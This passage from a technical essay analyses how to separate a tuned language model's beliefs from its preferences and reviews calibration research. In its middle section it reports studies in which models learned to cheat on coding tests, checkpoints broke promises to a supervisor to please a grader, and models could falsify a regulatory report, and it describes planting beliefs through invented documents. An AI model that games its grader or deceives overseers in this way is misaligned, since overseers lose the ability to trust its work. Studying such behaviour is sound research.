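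This freedom is much narrower than the freedom in the tuned policy. The whole change in probability depends on the single number $c$, and two propositions with the same utility keep the same relative probability. The theory can restrict the probabilities this much because it uses preferences among all propositions, whereas a policy for one prompt gives only the probabilities of answers. *subjective naturalism in decision theory savage vs jeffrey* mentions two ways to make the probabilities unique. One is to assume that utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any nonzero $c$ would then make some probabilities negative. The other is to take judgements about which proposition is more probable as basic data, alongside preferences.

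### Using the saved reference model

The developer of a tuned model usually still has the reference model and can use it to supply the distribution $p$. Setting $p=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ determines the utility up to a constant for each value of $\beta$, and that utility is the implicit reward. But this separates belief from preference only if the reference model's probabilities are credences about the world.

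In the coin example, the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 80% of sentences about it mention heads. If a grader rewards both answers equally, the tuned model keeps the reference model's probability of 0.8 for "heads". An observer who treats the reference probability as a credence will infer a credence of 0.8 and no preference. If the observer somehow knows that the model's credence is 0.6, they will instead infer, at $\beta=0.5$, that it prefers saying "heads" by 0.49. This apparent preference arises because writers mention heads more often than the coin lands heads, even though the grader rewarded both answers equally.

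The method also assumes that tuning did not change the model's beliefs. If training on checked answers taught the model that A was more likely to be true, the implicit reward computed from the log-ratio includes that change in belief.

Some researchers have tried to recover the reward from a tuned model's outputs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), a review of this approach, treats the reward as the missing part of the token-level decision process. The transitions are known, but they determine only how the text changes, not what the model believes about the world.

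Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tuned Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language. They then trained a new reward function to score the tuned models' non-toxic outputs above the untuned models' toxic ones. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, and in toxicity tests, new models tuned on them did as well as or better than models tuned on the original reward.

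In a simpler demonstration with sentences such as "The *person* is *adjective*", the recovered reward had a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. The method thus separated toxic from non-toxic text better than it ranked individual texts.

Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same outputs. Their method also used information that the tuned policy does not contain, because they chose the pairs by toxicity and compared the tuned model with its earlier version. When they left out the toxic examples in the simple demonstration, precision fell to 64%. The experiments therefore show that an auditor who already suspects what a model was tuned for can build a reward that reflects it, but they are weaker evidence that an auditor could discover an unknown reward.

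Even a perfectly recovered reward may mix belief with preference, because human graders judge what they think a model did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. Taken at face value, their feedback implies that they wanted the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré show how to infer the evaluators' values from such feedback, but their method assumes a model of the evaluators' beliefs. The remaining ambiguity disappears if those beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every relevant feature of the behaviour.

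### Varying the penalty, the reward or the stakes

A developer who can repeat the tuning doesn't need the reference model to find its probabilities. If $\Delta u$ is the utility gap, the tuned log-odds on A are

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\frac{\Delta u}{\beta}$$

Two runs with different penalties $\beta$ give two equations for two unknowns, the utility gap and the prior log-odds. In the example, the tuned probability is 0.917 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.803 at $\beta=1$, which correspond to log-odds of 2.41 and 1.41. Both $1/\beta$ and the log-odds fall by 1 between the runs, so the utility gap is 1. Subtracting this gap from the log-odds at $\beta=1$ leaves prior log-odds of 0.41, or a prior probability of 0.6.

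Changing the sampling temperature takes much less compute but doesn't help separate the prior from the reward, because it scales both by the same factor and so provides no second equation.

The developer could also reverse the reward, so that the grader gives the reward of 1 to B instead of A. The tuned probability of A at $\beta=0.5$ is then 0.17. Averaging the log-odds from the two runs cancels the reward and again gives 0.6. With several known rewards, the developer can check whether the same prior explains all the results.

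These methods recover the reference model's probabilities exactly if every run starts from the same model and reaches the optimum, and if changing the reward doesn't change what the model believes. But if those probabilities describe how often people write something, the recovered 0.6 is also a measure of how often people write it.

Bets measure credences about the world more directly. An experimenter can vary the payoffs for A and B until the agent is indifferent, and infer the credence from the ratio of the payoffs. For a language model, the experimenter would also have to allow for its prior tendency to write one answer, for example by swapping which answer earns which payoff. This method assumes that the model believes the stated payoffs, cares about them in proportion to their size, and values them equally whether A or B is true. If a payoff is worth 1.5 times as much to the model when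 A is true, scaling all the stakes up or down won't reveal it. Rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct are a special case with more structure.

### Changing what a model believes

An experimenter can also try to change a model's beliefs while leaving its preferences alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to study whether models do what they believe a grader rewards or what users and developers want. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the user behave alike when the grader rewards what the user wants.

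In the experiment, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim as true. Putting the claim in the prompt might not have worked, because the models could have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The documents described what different parties preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

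Changing one belief at a time wasn't enough to show whom a model was trying to please, because a new belief about one party could also change its beliefs about another. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that European law preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, it began using them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

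Højmark and colleagues therefore tested a case where the grader's and users' preferences conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then subtracted the second copy's log-odds of using comprehensions from the first's. This cancels the model's existing tendency to use comprehensions, much as reversing a reward cancels the reference odds. A positive difference means that the model followed the grader's preference over the users'.

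The researchers validated the measure on versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute partly to the original model leaning the same way. The research group Redwood Research supplied another version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

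They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gap between two other parties changed comparatively little when the documents set them against each other.

A further test, described in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one version of the documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other their preferences were reversed:

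| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap was also larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. Its ordinary outputs could not have shown this dependence. The inference assumes that fine-tuning on the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. The measure can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

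The experiment also doesn't fully separate belief from preference, because the size of the gap depends on both. Suppose a model's utility is higher by $w$ when it follows the grader's preference, and the documents give it a credence $c$ that the grader prefers comprehensions. Its expected gain from using comprehensions is $w(2c-1)$, which equals 1 both when $w=1$ and $c=1$ and when $w=2$ and $c=0.75$. A growing gap could therefore mean that later checkpoints put more weight on following the grader or that they absorbed the documents more thoroughly.

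Højmark and colleagues found that neither this alternative nor several others adequately explained the trend. The small changes for other pairs of parties are also evidence against a general improvement in learning from documents. But inferring the strength of a preference from the gap would require an independent measure of how firmly each checkpoint held the new belief.

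## Recovering credences from models rewarded only for correct answers

An observer can't infer both beliefs and preferences from one policy, but in RLVR the preferences are known. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an answer's expected reward is its probability of being correct. Someone who knows the reference model and $\beta$ can then try to calculate that probability from the tuned policy. The calculation is exact if the policy is the theoretical optimum. But when the KL penalty is very weak, the policy gives almost all its probability to one answer, and the calculation becomes useless in practice.

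### Inverting the policy

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ is correct. When rewards are uncertain, the KL-regularised optimum depends on each answer's expected reward, as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states, so

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(p(y)/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from another removes the normalising constant:

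$$p(A)-p(B)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

The log-ratios give only the differences between the answers' probabilities. If exactly one of the listed answers must be correct, their probabilities sum to 1, so each probability can be calculated from the differences.

Suppose A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reference model also gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4}$, which raises its probability to 0.691. The log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.4, so the inferred difference in $p$ is $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, and the inversion returns 0.6 and 0.4.

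The reference model doesn't have to be accurate. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is correct only 30% of the time, the tuned model still answers A 80% of the time. But the log-ratios now differ by −0.8, and the inversion correctly returns 0.3.

The table shows how often the optimal policy would answer B for two different values of $p(A)$, again with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4:

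| $\beta$ | Probability of B if A is correct 60% of the time | Probability of B if A is correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | $7\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.01 | $1\times10^{-9}$ | $1\times10^{-35}$ |
| 0.001 | $10^{-87}$ | $10^{-348}$ |

At $\beta=0.01$, credences of 60% and 90% differ only in how small they make the probability of B, an answer the model would never write in either case. An error in the log-ratio does little harm in itself, because the formula multiplies it by $\beta$, but a tiny error in B's probability can be a huge error in its log-ratio. Suppose training stops when B still has a probability of one in a thousand. The inversion then returns 0.53 in both cases. Further training could raise the objective by less than 0.001, and the model samples B so rarely that few updates would act on it directly.

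Penalties this weak are used in practice. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) both used a coefficient of 0.001 when training language models.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the single best guess, whether that guess has a 51% or a 99% chance of being correct. A policy that hasn't yet reached the optimum does depend on $p$, but also on how long training has lasted. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how fast the log-odds change under idealised gradient ascent. For two answers, its equation simplifies to

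$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=2\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,\big(p(A)-p(B)\big)$$

Training with a gap in $p$ of 0.2 therefore produces the same policy as training for a third as long with a gap of 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies RLVR with unreliable graders, likewise finds that probabilities go to 0 or 1 without a penalty.

### Where the probability comes from

Most questions used in RLVR have a fixed answer. A grader that accepts "Canberra" as the capital of Australia will accept it every time, so $p$ is 1 for that question considered by itself. A value such as 0.6 arises because the same parameters have to answer many questions, some of which the network can't distinguish.

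Suppose the network responds identically to 1,000 questions, and A is correct for 600 of them. Training on those 600 raises the probability of A, and training on the other 400 lowers it. The average effect is the same as for a single question whose answer is randomly A 60% of the time. A better network might separate the questions into two groups of 500, with A correct for 90% of one group and 30% of the other. Its values of $p$ would be 0.9 and 0.3, although the questions and their answers are the same.

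Bereket and Leskovec created this situation in a synthetic experiment. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. Their small model received only a question's category, so the most it could learn about the question was that category's rate of "yes" answers.

The probability is therefore relative to the information that the network uses, as a person's credence is relative to their evidence. For reasoning models, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) explicitly defines the probability of being correct as an average given the question and the text the model has written so far. This probability can change as the model reasons, and it differs from the model's overall success rate on the question.

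A network that has memorised its training questions can tell them all apart, so its values of $p$ on them approach 0 or 1. These values are correct for the training questions but a poor guide to new ones.

Inverting a policy gives the probability that the grader passes an answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. For a grader that reverses its verdict at a known rate $f$, Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, gives the pass probability as $f+(1-2f)p$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time, answer A in the example passes 58% of the time, and the inversion returns 0.58 instead of 0.6. Someone who knows $f$ can correct for this.

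### How strongly training concentrates on one answer

Researchers often observe the concentration that the theory predicts. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, cite four studies in which training on right-or-wrong rewards caused "entropy collapse", a sharp fall in how widely a model spreads its probability. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites three studies of RLVR's tendency to reduce success over many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level.

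Puri and colleagues tested models on medical cases in which several diagnoses fit the description. They sampled three responses from a model trained by ordinary RLVR, and only 62% of the answers were distinct. They also trained a model to list three answers in one response, with a reward for each correct one. All its answers were distinct, and its sets contained more correct diagnoses, with an average score of 0.79 against 0.62 for the ordinary model. Its first answer was correct 42% of the time, against 50% for the ordinary model. This model also received a separate reward for giving different answers, so the comparison shows that the ordinary model repeats itself but doesn't measure how much of the repetition RLVR caused.

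Concentration can also occur where $p$ plays no role. Dymetman studied sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, counting a sequence as correct if its last token matched its first. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy keeps all nine in the proportions the reference model gave them. Dymetman then restricted the policy so that the last token could depend only on the middle one. At $\beta=0.2$, this policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on a single sequence.

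The restricted policy can't match the ideal one, and under a weak penalty it gains more from being correct than from staying varied. Large language models are far less restricted, but Dymetman cites proofs that some simple correctness checks define distributions that no model of the usual kind can match. In the toy problem, even a policy that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed under weak penalties when trained by gradient ascent. So when a model always gives the same answer, other answers may have been certain to be correct, and the model's consistency doesn't show that its answer had the highest $p$.

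### Overconfidence caused by the optimiser

Bereket and Leskovec's results are sometimes relevant to this question, but they used a different reward. Their models reported a probability that the outcome would be "yes", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the reported probability equals the true rate, so optimising it should produce calibrated reports.

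Standard GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group. In a synthetic experiment, removing this division lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.239 to 0.002. ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed frequency. The model trained with standard GRPO learned to report 1% for every category with a true rate below one half, and 99% for every category above it.

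They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 with GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two other algorithms that don't do this division, including PPO, had errors of about 0.04. All four algorithms were about equally accurate when judged only on whether each reported probability fell on the right side of 50%.

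To see how the bias arises, suppose the true rate is 70% and the model samples two reports, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward for 0.8 is 0.29 higher when the outcome is "yes" and 0.69 lower when it is "no". On average, 0.8 is slightly worse, because $0.7\times0.29$ is less than $0.3\times0.69$. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal in size, so only how often each report gets the higher reward matters. The report of 0.8 does so 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards more extreme reports.

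The bias comes from the optimiser, so these experiments are not evidence about how a reward for correct answers affects calibration. They matter for the inversion because it assumes that training maximises the stated objective. With two possible answers and a reward for correctness, the division magnifies the reward by $1/\sqrt{\pi(A)\pi(B)}$ in large groups. Combined with an ordinary KL penalty at $\beta=0.5$, this would raise A's probability in the example to 0.80 instead of 0.69. The standard formula would then give A a 75% chance of being correct, when the true figure is 60%.

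### Answer frequencies as credences

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and different chains can lead to different answers. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all possible chains, which nobody can compute exactly. Researchers instead sample many responses, group those that give the same answer, and use the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

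At the KL-regularised optimum, this share estimates $\pi^*$, which was 0.691 in the example where $p$ was 0.6. Recovering $p$ would require sampling the reference model as well. That approach fails when the penalty is weak, because 50 samples are too few to distinguish an answer of probability one in a thousand from one of probability one in a billion.

For base models, answer frequencies are often good credences without any inversion. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each mathematics or trivia question. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones.

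Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy training. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is correct for only 60% of them. Making that answer less likely on those questions would lower the loss, so training should make this change if it is easy to learn. But to learn it, the network needs information, before it writes the first word, about which answers it is likely to give. In support of this, they found that models were better calibrated where a small add-on could learn to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone.

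The argument doesn't apply to reward-based tuning, and many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, calibration was much worse after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

Reasoning instead made base models underconfident on easier mathematics problems. Their most frequent answer was almost always correct, but they gave it in much less than 100% of samples because some reasoning chains contained errors that the majority vote removed. The share of chains that reach an answer therefore partly measures how reliably the model reasons, and a person who saw all 50 chains could reasonably be more confident in the most frequent answer than its share suggests.

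A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-tuned chat version more than those of its base version. Even if the chat model gives the same answer fifty times to one wording, it may therefore answer differently when the question is paraphrased.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured the effect of RLVR itself. They trained three models on 10,000 questions and tested them on four question-answering datasets. Their confidence score is 1 if all samples agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. They also trained the same models with an additional reward, called CSR, which favours agreement among correct answers and disagreement among incorrect ones. The table gives the average calibration error:

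| Model family | Before training | After RLVR | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

RLVR hardly changed the calibration of answer frequencies, which is evidence against the idea that it always destroys this information. But training was fairly light. Qwen's accuracy on the training dataset's test questions rose by only 2 percentage points. Llama's rose by 12, and its calibration error increased on three of the four datasets.

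CSR improved calibration but somewhat lowered accuracy on the dataset used for training. However, it doesn't make an answer's frequency equal to its probability $p$ of being correct. If the two rewards have equal weight and there are many possible wrong answers, the best policy repeats an answer if its $p$ is above one half, and otherwise scatters its answers widely. Agreement among a perfectly trained model's answers would therefore show only whether $p$ is above or below one half. The measured improvement depends partly on training stopping before the model reaches that policy.

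### Rewarding the log-probability of the correct answer

If the developer has a reference answer for each question, the reward can depend on the probability that the model gives to that answer after reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards. Suppose the correct answer is A 60% of the time and B otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. If the reward is the probability of the reference answer, the expected reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, the same as when the model is rewarded only for correct answers, and it is highest at $q=1$. If the reward is the log-probability, the optimum is $q=0.6$, as in cross-entropy training. The tuned probability is then the credence, and reading it requires neither the reference model nor $\beta$.

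They tested both on mathematics with models of 3 billion parameters. "Greedy" accuracy is the percentage correct when the model always writes its most likely next token. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the reference answer after one chain of thought, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average probability of one half per token:

| Model and test | Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy when sampling | Perplexity |
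|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, MATH | Correctness reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama, MATH | Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | None | 14.0 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Correctness reward | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Log-probability reward | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |

After training on correctness, sampling was about as accurate as greedy generation. This would be expected if the model nearly always gave the same answer, because sampling would rarely change it. After training on log-probabilities, sampling was much less accurate than greedy generation, just as guessing "heads" 60% of the time is less accurate than always guessing it when a coin is biased toward heads. Sampling also changes the reasoning, so the gap doesn't come only from the spread of final answers.

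The log-probability reward led to much lower perplexities than the correctness reward. Training Qwen on correctness made the reference answers less probable, even though its accuracy nearly tripled, because a correctness reward is nearly the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 1% or zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't measure calibration directly, but low perplexity is incompatible with frequent, confident errors. The log-probability reward was less successful on long written answers and proofs, where the models almost stopped reasoning and did no better than after supervised fine-tuning.

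*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing a correctness reward by the answer's probability. This has the same effect, and the policy settles at 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. The resulting update to the logits is the same as in ordinary training to predict the correct answer. The paper's experiments tested whether this preserved variety, but not whether the frequencies were calibrated.

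The effect of a score depends on how the training algorithm uses it. Yuan considers a reward of 1 minus the squared error of the probability that the model gave to the answer it chose. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. Choosing the correct option earns 0.75, while choosing the wrong options earns 0.91 and 0.96, because the model gave them low probabilities. A standard algorithm that treats these scores as fixed rewards will reinforce the least likely wrong answer most. With only two options, the scores are always equal and the model learns nothing. In one run, this reward cut accuracy on a set of rating questions from 63.6% to 11.1%. Yuan avoided the collapse by using the squared error as a loss and adjusting the probability directly to reduce it.

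## Token probabilities and stated confidence after fine-tuning

In theory, rewarding a model only for correct answers should make it more confident in its answers than its accuracy justifies. Whether real chat models are overconfident in this way depends partly on how researchers measure their confidence.

### How researchers measure calibration

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence as the probability of the token for the chosen letter. For an open question, they can use the previous section's measure, the share of sampled responses that have the most common meaning. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or as a phrase such as "somewhat high" that they convert to a number. In a method called P(True), they show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true".

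Every method produces a list of confidences, each paired with a right or wrong answer. A reliability diagram sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, warn that the diagram can mislead because it doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. The expected calibration error (ECE) corrects for this by weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

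$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and answers 40 questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. The first group contains 60% of the questions, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.15=0.09$. The model gets 69 of the 100 questions right. If it reported a confidence of 0.69 for every question, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

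### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A model tuned with RLHF looked overconfident, but dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on all the tests. That temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and a probability of 0.9 to 0.71.

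The formula for the optimal policy suggests why one temperature might be enough. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference model gives A its true chance $p$ of being correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The tuned log-odds on A are then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$. With $\beta=1/3$, tuning raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.73 and one of 0.9 to 0.99. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 0.60 and 0.86, close to the original values. Anthropic had tuned its model on human preferences, so the cause may have been different. But no temperature could have worked if tuning had erased the differences between likely and unlikely answers.

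OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after tuning with PPO, measured on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, published the same year, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which they estimated by sampling, and often had about half the ECE. Many researchers concluded that a chat model's stated confidence was the better measure.

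### Which stage of training does the damage

The previous section described Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that cross-entropy training makes base models calibrated. Part of this argument is a theorem. Let $c$ be the total probability that a model gives to its most likely answer, adding up all its wordings. Consider an adjustment that multiplies the probability of each of those wordings by $e^{\tau}$ and rescales, where $\tau$ can depend on $c$. Among questions with confidence $c$, the average loss changes at the following rate when the adjustment begins:

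$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\tau}\Big|_{\tau=0}=c-\mathrm{acc}(c)$$

If the confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best adjustment reduces the confidence to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. The slope is zero at every level of confidence only if the model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

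The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn, and they support this assumption with weaker theoretical results and with experiments. They also assume that the test questions resemble the training data. They would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions target common misconceptions.

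The more than 650 evaluations used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for the mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning. Base models were well calibrated in both styles without reasoning, which suggests that grouping answers by meaning works even when the wording varies. With reasoning, the instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K's school problems and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2's harder ones, so tuning doesn't always produce overconfidence.

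The comparison that best separates the training stages uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO on top of that. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO version, which had large calibration errors. The theory predicts this pattern because DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, drops the cross-entropy loss. Double counting would also produce it, as in the earlier example where DPO added the coin's bias to a reference model that already reflected it.

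Zhu and colleagues found almost the opposite when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and responses, then applied RLHF with PPO. Supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse, and longer training generally worsened it further. RLHF caused no significant additional harm, even after three passes through the data.

The supervised data may explain part of the disagreement. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, whose examples an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and less with conversations written by volunteers. Cross-entropy training calibrates a model to its training text, but repeated passes over a small, uniform dataset can make it overconfident about other text. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, which engineers often keep training after the loss on new data starts to rise.

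The RLHF result is also weaker evidence than it seems. For that stage, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Their supervised experiments showed that LoRA limits the loss of calibration. The model was also miscalibrated before RLHF began.

Light training on a bad reward can leave calibration almost unchanged. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After 750 training steps, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a change that was not statistically significant. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, so it may have learned little from the reward.

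A comparison of six recent models shows much larger changes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested each base model and its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. They ran the tuned version both with the base model's plain prompt and in the chat format, which marks the turns of a user and an assistant. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities, and the accuracy of the tuned model in the chat format:

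| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Accuracy, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 74% |

Tuning raised the average error by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. Most of the increase therefore comes from changes to the model's parameters rather than the prompt. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised and reward-based tuning, because the developers released only the finished models.

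### Stated confidence rises too

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented each of the four options as the answer and prompted the models for a confidence that it was correct. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the tuned versions in the chat format. The ECE of P(True) rose from 0.10 to 0.29. These errors aren't comparable with those in the table because three of every four answers in this test were wrong, so a model that always output 90% would have an ECE of 0.65. But the increase after tuning shows that asking for a percentage doesn't avoid the effect of tuning.

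In a further test, they changed only whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn or the user's. The tuned models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Moving the answer to the user's turn also reduced the calibration error, so developers can use it as an easy partial remedy.

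The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so an option's appearance in the assistant's turn was no evidence that it was correct. If the model had chosen the answer itself, some extra confidence could have been reasonable, because a model's choice is evidence for an option if the model usually picks the best one. The model's confidences in the four options should sum to 100%, but the sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be its own. The sum still averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, so the bias toward its own answers accounts for only part of the overconfidence.

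Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, identified RLHF as a likely cause of overconfidence. They had models answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The supervised fine-tuned versions gave a range of scores, while the versions further tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones.

They then tested reward models on pairs of identical responses that differed only in an added confidence score. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10, and the other had one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the dataset labelled the response as the better or the worse of its original pair. A policy trained on such a reward can therefore get a higher reward by stating high confidence, regardless of its answer. This experiment tests the reward directly,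 so it is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of models before and after tuning.

### What the tuned probabilities still reveal

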